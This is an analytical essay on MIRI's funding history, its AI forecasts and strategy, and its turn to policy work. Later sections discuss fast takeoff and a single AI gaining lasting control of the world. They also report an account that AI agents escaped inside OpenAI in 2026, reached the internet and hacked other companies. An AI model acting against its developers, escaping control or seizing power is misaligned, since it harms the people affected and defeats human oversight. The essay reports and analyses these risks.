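Open Phil had complaints beyond the research. It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid of being associated with it. Apart from Jessica Taylor, MIRI's staff had very little hands-on experience of machine learning. Open Phil said there was a strong chance it would renew the grant after a year, but that after two years it would probably want a stronger case for the research, impressive machine learning results or some other new benefit.

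Much of this supports funding MIRI regardless of how valuable its mathematics was. A donor who cared only about the agent foundations research would find little encouragement in it, except that Open Phil was unsure of its own verdict.

### MIRI's reply

When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it called the reviews "generally negative" and found most of the criticisms reasonable. It added that they mostly matched predictions Soares had made in advance. Nick Beckstead, who led Open Phil's investigation, had asked for these predictions before sending the papers out. Soares (2016) includes them in an appendix to *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*.

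| Paper | Soares's chance of "good" from outside reviewers | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | Lukewarm |
| Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays | 8% | One reviewer found gaps in the proof, and the other thought it added very little |
| Optimal Predictors | 25% | Very mixed |
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 10% | Strong praise |

Soares correctly expected little enthusiasm for the first two papers, but he gave only a 10% chance to the one reviewers liked best. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone found serious technical flaws. A reviewer later found several problems in the proofs of the "Asymptotic Convergence" paper. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor posted clarifications.

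Soares was honest to make these forecasts, but they don't help much in judging the work. Reviewers would be unimpressed whether it was unimportant or was important in ways outsiders couldn't appreciate. Yudkowsky had argued beforehand that difficult proofs were the wrong thing to look for. He thought the benefit came mainly from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were open, and that the techniques that eventually worked would look obvious afterwards. That may be true, but it means outsiders can't judge the work by the difficulty of its proofs, and they have few other ways to tell whether it is good.

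Soares thought the real disagreement was that he was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI arrived first. In the second AMA, MIRI said that even the main points of disagreement were in dispute, and that much of the disagreement came down to "diverging inchoate mathematical intuitions". The person answering also listed their own errors in explaining the research to Open Phil as a candidate for MIRI's biggest mistake of the year. They had overestimated how many concepts the two sides shared.

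### Working outside academic publishing

Academic journals might have offered donors another check on quality. In 2015 Soares said publishing more was a very high priority for him. Journals had rejected several of MIRI's papers because of their "weird AI motivation", though he expected this to become less of a problem. A bigger obstacle was that three researchers had to run workshops, assess recruits, attend conferences, do the research and write it up. He hoped for more and better publications from 2016.

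A year later, MIRI's staff defended working outside universities. Their researchers had no teaching or committee duties, and no career pressure to turn out papers. They chose problems that academia and industry were unlikely to work on, and approached them from unusual angles. Philosophers who study decisions often ask which choice seems reasonable to the person making it, while MIRI asked how to program a robot that would reliably choose well. The approach had some success by academic standards, with two papers in 2016 at a leading conference on uncertainty in AI. But academics will find it hard to judge work on problems chosen because they fit academia badly, so donors lose the usual way of checking its quality.

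### Gregory Lewis and the bet

Gregory Lewis missed the second AMA and asked about MIRI's publication record in a comment on its fundraising post. Bensinger replied that if MIRI recreated the pressure to publish, it would be "better off based at a university". He also said that Open Phil's review had left out the only paper MIRI sent that was written with academic publication and outreach in mind.

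Lewis was not persuaded. He could accept that MIRI's research might not help, because the problem is obscure and a variety of approaches seems desirable. He worried more that the output was unimpressive regardless. He thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair given how MIRI and Open Phil had selected the papers, but he struggled to imagine a fairer hearing, since both Dewey and Christiano had worked with MIRI. He wrote that MIRI looked "more like a mystical tradition than a research group" if even they needed long conversations to see the value of the work.

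Soares agreed that two of the papers were technically unimpressive, and said the proof in one had taken less than a week. MIRI had sent them because the difficulty of reconciling their approaches had led to logical induction. He called their use in the external review an honest miscommunication. He was surprised by the gap with Dewey and blamed himself for answering Dewey's questions poorly until late in the process. He thought risk-averse donors were right to wait for clearer successes.

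Lewis had the better of this argument, I think most readers would say, on the evidence then available.

Soares was asking donors to trust a judgement that MIRI had failed to explain to well-qualified people who wanted to understand it, though he was candid about this.

They also disagreed about why donations were slow. With four days of the fundraiser left, MIRI had raised about $384,000. Soares worried that donors expected Open Phil to meet MIRI's funding needs by itself. Lewis thought they might have lost enthusiasm after reading the review, or might be waiting until the last moment. The final total was about $205,000 higher, so some donors probably were waiting.

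Lewis had meanwhile bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Phil's next review would not judge MIRI's research more favourably. The loser would donate the money to a charity of the winner's choice.

### The 2017 grant and after

Shulman won the bet. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its annual budget. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found a comparable researcher who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several other grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement. Lewis wrote that he was "wiser, albeit poorer", and Shulman had him send the $1,000 to MIRI.

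One strong review made Open Phil more confident that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. Open Phil still remained sceptical, because most of its advisers' opinions and arguments were unfavourable. That chance may be enough for a funder that can afford many grants that are unlikely to succeed, but it is a weaker reason for someone choosing a single charity.

The doubts about the research's relevance have proved better founded than the doubts about its quality. Logical induction impressed at least one excellent outside judge, and theorists still use it. But developers built today's most capable AI with deep learning, and the advisers expected MIRI's work to help least with AI built that way. The 2017 grant also supported MIRI during its years of private research, which Soares later said had largely failed. Judged on the research alone, Open Phil's refusal of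 the larger grant in 2016 looks right.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 in 2019 and $7,703,750 in 2020, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) and its list of related grants. MIRI then held no fundraiser until December 2025, when it sought $6 million and raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. Early in 2026 it received another $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). These gifts and the fundraiser together roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. By then, however, donors were mainly funding policy work and public communication.

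## When AI would arrive, which routes looked open, and what other groups were for

MIRI's recent donors have funded policy work because its staff came to believe that AI smarter than people would probably arrive before anyone knew how to align it. In 2015 and 2016, the staff were much less sure about the timing.

### Forecasts of arrival

Asked in 2015 when AI would arrive, Soares answered "Eventually." Barring a global catastrophe first, his 90% confidence interval was "maybe 5 to 80 years. That is to say, I don't know." A year later someone asked whether the staff shared Open Phil's view that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Taylor, answering for MIRI, said she did.

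Both forecasts are hard to prove wrong. Soares's interval runs from mid-2020 to mid-2095, so only AGI arriving before it began, or failing to arrive by its end, would count against him. He gave no median. On a logarithmic scale, twenty years is halfway between five and eighty, so a smooth curve would have its midpoint in 2035 and put about a quarter of the probability before 2027. That is only a reconstruction, and he might have rejected it. Taylor's figure of "more than 10%" by 2036 is even harder to fault. It would be consistent with transformative AI not arriving by then, since 10% is a small chance, and an arrival would show that the possibility deserved to be taken seriously, though someone who said 50% would deserve more credit.

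Taylor also named four signs she would watch for: how well current algorithms did on tasks requiring various abilities, how much their performance depended on programmers adjusting them for each task, how much they would improve with better hardware, and whether many credible AI researchers thought transformative AI was close.

MIRI's expectations have since moved toward the early end of Soares's range. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years, though one person said 52. In *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to the risk, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away.

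Some outside forecasters now expect it sooner still. The AI Futures Project is a group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within the year 2027. Its forecasts changed quickly during 2026:

- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%.
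- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter.
- On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed things down much. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Even the most bullish of them had previously given only a 50% chance of this before 2029.

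The November change rests largely on one estimate by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn their conclusion.

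AI abilities have advanced a long way since the AMAs. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) review the past year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay named after the book that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. They describe AI agents that automate software tasks lasting hours, and an Anthropic model, Mythos, that can hack at the level of a nation state. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, it will come about twelve years after Soares's answer. That is well inside his interval, but the interval was wide enough to include nearly any date.

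### A fast takeoff and one dominant system

Soares was more definite about what would happen after AI reached roughly the human level. He "fairly strongly" expected a fast takeoff, meaning a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. He thought it would be hard to build a system that was better than people at designing AI, and had access to its own software and to new hardware, but did not rapidly improve itself. He saw three possible exceptions. Hardware might strongly limit the best systems, or every operator of every system might remove all incentives to self-improve. He thought both unlikely. More plausibly, the first such system might be built not to improve itself but still be strong enough to prevent other people's systems from taking off, though he called this a difficult target to hit.

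He added that he had recently been at a dinner full of AI scientists, some of them very sceptical about long-term safety, who all said they expected a fast takeoff. He couldn't reconcile this with a survey by Bostrom in which a minority expected one. Another reader suggested that the first person to speak had expected a fast takeoff and the rest had gone along with it.

Ryan Carey objected that self-improvement might not become very useful until a system was, say, 20 times as clever as a human. In that case, the first superhuman system could improve for a while and then level off. Soares replied from his "experience as an agent at roughly the human level of intelligence". He thought he would become superintelligent pretty quickly if he had a readable version of his own source code, money to speed up his thinking and the ability to make many copies of himself. Carey's scenario required hardware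 to be the bottleneck, and in 2015 it didn't look like one.

Soares was right about the copies. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe swarms of agents at OpenAI coordinating with each other in the summer of 2026. But today's AI consists of trained networks that people only partly understand, and hardware matters more than he allowed. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected progress to slow as growth in training compute slowed, not counting any help from AI itself. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up AI research even though it can't yet replace the best researchers, so self-improvement has started gradually, but it could still become very fast later.

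In the long run Soares expected a "singleton", a single system or group with lasting control over the world. He thought several powers could coexist only if many systems stayed at about the same level for a long time. This was more likely, in his view, if developers published early AGI designs and the first algorithms were so inefficient that all the major players advanced slowly and at the same pace. His historical examples were humans displacing other animals, agriculture displacing hunting and gathering, the British Empire and industrialization. He expected superintelligent systems to be much better than the Romans at "finishing the job".

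The examples support a weaker conclusion than he wanted. Farming took over most of the world without giving any one group control of it, so a method can spread everywhere while many rivals use it. The takeoff argument is better evidence for a singleton, since a system that improves fast enough could get too far ahead for the others to catch up.

### Two routes, and Wei Dai's objection

In the 2015 session, Wei Dai, a Forum member, asked Soares how he knew that MIRI's work was good on balance. Dai said it was easy to imagine the work being irrelevant, because mainstream researchers might succeed by trial and error or by imitating the brain. It could also do harm if MIRI published ideas that helped others build an unfriendly AI.

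Soares saw only two routes to a good outcome. Someone could build an aligned AGI powerful enough to stop misaligned systems from taking off. Or the world could coordinate on a very large scale, either to proceed slowly or to skip straight to whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. He thought emulation would require coordination because what people learned about brains along the way would probably let someone build a brain-like AI first. Both routes looked hard to him, and aligned AGI looked "slightly more promising", but he strongly supported attempts to make the other more feasible.

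Daniel Dewey, then at FHI, had written a paper listing four strategies for a fast takeoff, including international coordination. He said in the thread that people should keep all four open, along with any that nobody had thought of yet.

Soares argued that the default path led "almost entirely" to unfriendly AI, so if MIRI's research helped someone build one, it would mostly bring forward a disaster that was coming anyway. The same research might also make an aligned AGI possible, so it "creates some wins and moves some losses sooner". He thought this was a fair trade, so he could accept that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably hasten advanced AI.

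How good the trade is depends on how bad the default is. Let p be the chance that things go well without the research. Suppose the research rescues a fraction g of the futures that would have gone badly, and ruins a fraction h of those that would have gone well, because people have less time to prepare. It helps on balance only if

g(1 − p) > hp.

If, for illustration, g is 1% and h is 5%, the research helps when p is below about 17% and does harm when p is above that. Soares assumed that p is very small. By the same argument, someone who thinks things will probably turn out fine should reach the opposite conclusion.

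Nobody has shown that p is that small. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI scientists, as giving AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. In April 2024 Hinton put the risk at more than 50%. Neither estimate justifies treating the default as already lost, unless he meant much more than 50%. Events in 2026 give MIRI's view some support. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, agents got loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. This is good evidence that current methods can produce AI that acts against its developers' wishes, but people survived it and have had a chance to learn from it.

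The trade has two other drawbacks. Bringing a disaster forward by ten years takes ten years of life from everyone alive, which seems minor only when compared with the whole future of humanity. It also leaves less time for global coordination, the route Soares said he wanted to widen. Soares also cited the rule that if you see a big fire, you should try to put it out without worrying too much about starting worse fires elsewhere. That rule doesn't answer Dai's question about whether MIRI might be adding to the danger.

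MIRI's mathematics probably did little of the harm that Dai feared. Developers built today's systems by the sort of trial and error Dai had described, so the concern that the mathematics would be irrelevant is the stronger part of the objection.

### The odds, and who would use the results

In 2016 a reader asked whether MIRI still gave itself a "medium" probability of success. Soares, answering for MIRI, said the word came from old discussions of whether people should act on tiny chances of enormous benefits, where "medium" meant something like 1% or 10%, as opposed to the odds of winning a lottery. He defined success as making sure that the first AGI designs were easy to align. He said MIRI's odds of achieving this were not "stellar", but he was comfortable putting them above 1%. He gave humanity as a whole a "fairly low" probability of success, with wide error bars.

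These answers rebut the charge that donating to MIRI meant backing a tiny chance of a huge payoff, but they don't help a donor compare MIRI with another charity. "Higher than 1%" could mean 2% or 30%, and Soares described no calculation behind it.

Bourgon answered for MIRI on how an alignment solution would reach whoever was building AGI. He said the plan would depend on whether the results worked for any AGI or only for a limited kind, and on how much they revealed about building a misaligned one. MIRI had good relationships with many leading AI teams, most of which he considered fairly safety-conscious. He expected those teams to adopt MIRI's alignment tools eagerly if an expert could easily see that the tools were useful. Ideally there would be a single collaborative project, so that only one team needed persuading. A law that every AGI must be built in a certain way did not seem feasible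 to him.

Nobody has been able to test this, because MIRI never produced such tools. Bourgon's conditions also assume away much of the difficulty. People will use a tool that obviously works and costs little, but a company racing its rivals may hesitate to adopt one that is slow or expensive, or whose benefits experts dispute.

Two related questions got no reply. One reader asked what MIRI would do if it had credible evidence that Google would create AGI within five years, and another asked what it would do if strong AI were a year away and alignment was still unsolved.

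### MIRI among the other groups

In 2015 Soares said that FLI did no research of its own and that most people at FHI worked on broader strategic questions or other existential risks. He knew of a few individuals working on alignment itself, including Armstrong at FHI, but to his knowledge nobody outside MIRI was working toward a theory of highly reliable advanced agents. If MIRI disappeared, he said, he would "strongly suggest building something like a MIRI".

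He argued that some problems are hard to see until you try to solve them. In his example, it was Kepler, "up to his elbows in epicycle data", and not the armchair philosophers, who rid astronomy of epicycles. The example has the same weakness as the Kolmogorov comparison, since Kepler had observations to check his ideas against. But others now want the sort of foundations Soares had in mind, such as RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers. It aims to define safety precisely and design systems whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment, on the grounds that testing can find failures but can't show that there are none.

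By October 2016 more groups were working on AI safety. Besides OpenAI and Russell's centre, Bourgon pointed to a safety team at DeepMind and a growing technical group at FHI. Soares thought the "Concrete Problems" paper might mark the point when AI researchers became comfortable voicing concerns they had long held in private. Taylor thought MIRI was still unusual in asking how to use extremely powerful AI safely, while most researchers were asking how to build practical systems.

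A reader asked whether MIRI felt competitive with OpenAI and how it had changed MIRI's plans. Bensinger, answering for MIRI, regarded OpenAI as a collaborator and placed it with DeepMind, as an organisation that mainly made AI more capable but took an unusual interest in long-term safety. He listed five effects:

1. OpenAI was better placed to spread the basic idea that long-run AI risk is serious, so MIRI could be more confident about scaling back its own outreach.
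2. Another leading laboratory meant more opportunities for conflict and arms races, so MIRI spent more of its outreach time encouraging the big players to collaborate.
3. As a nonprofit that said it wanted cooperation, OpenAI might be a useful mediator between leading research groups.
4. Growing interest in safety at OpenAI and Google made it more valuable to connect alignment with machine learning. This was one reason for the machine learning agenda.
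5. More money for cutting-edge AI would bring AGI sooner, so MIRI gave slightly more attention to research that would help in that case.

The first hope came true, largely because of ChatGPT, which did more than any argument to get politicians talking about AI. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Both fears also came true. Companies are now racing toward superintelligence, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of MIRI's staff enough to shorten their forecasts. The connection between the two fields also grew, mostly without MIRI, which soon dropped its machine learning agenda.

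The hope that OpenAI would act as a mediator has fared worst. OpenAI has not slowed the race, whatever it has done to promote cooperation. Yudkowsky and colleagues complain that it was not open about its runaway agents until the end of July 2026. Even then, they write, its first announcements understated how serious the incident was.

### The turn to policy

In the 2015 thread, Soares was also asked which part of reducing existential risk was most neglected, and he answered "Policy work / international coordination." He explained that knowing how to build an aligned AI would not ensure that anyone built one, and that an international arms race would make building one much harder. He expected to think "lots more" about global coordination as executive director. He did not answer a reader who asked how to make progress on it, and MIRI spent the next few years hiring researchers. This was reasonable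 for a group of mathematicians who thought alignment was the slightly better route, but it left policy and coordination to others.

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023, and Bourgon, by then chief executive, explained the new one in 2024. MIRI had come to think it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed in time. Meanwhile, the public and politicians had responded better than expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. At a US Senate forum, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking attendees for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

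MIRI's main aim became an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it from careless or malicious users. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. In 2016 Bourgon had called a much milder law infeasible. He now thought such efforts were very unlikely to save anyone, but every other plan he knew of looked worse.

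One MIRI staff member dissented, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength beyond the short term, and that it should work on safety standards and on technical arguments aimed at regulators and AI companies. This person thought influencing the companies was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. A Forum commenter was harsher, predicting that MIRI would gain little political influence and would put people off technical research.

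The commenter underestimated how much attention MIRI would get. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a bestseller, praised by people as different as Steve Bannon and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Congressman Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026. In September, Yudkowsky and colleagues marked its first anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies. But the attention has not yet led to a halt in AI development, and it is hard to say how much MIRI changed opinion, because ChatGPT and the runaway agents were pushing it in the same direction.

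Policy is also much less neglected than it was in 2015. That same month, world leaders at the United Nations called for pacing and coordination in AI development. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed this on behalf of FLI but said practical solutions were needed. The campaigner Miotti (2026) argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act without waiting for another warning shot. MIRI therefore needs a better reason for its present work than the one Soares gave in 2015, and the best available is urgency. The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down much, and MIRI is asking governments for a deliberate slowdown.
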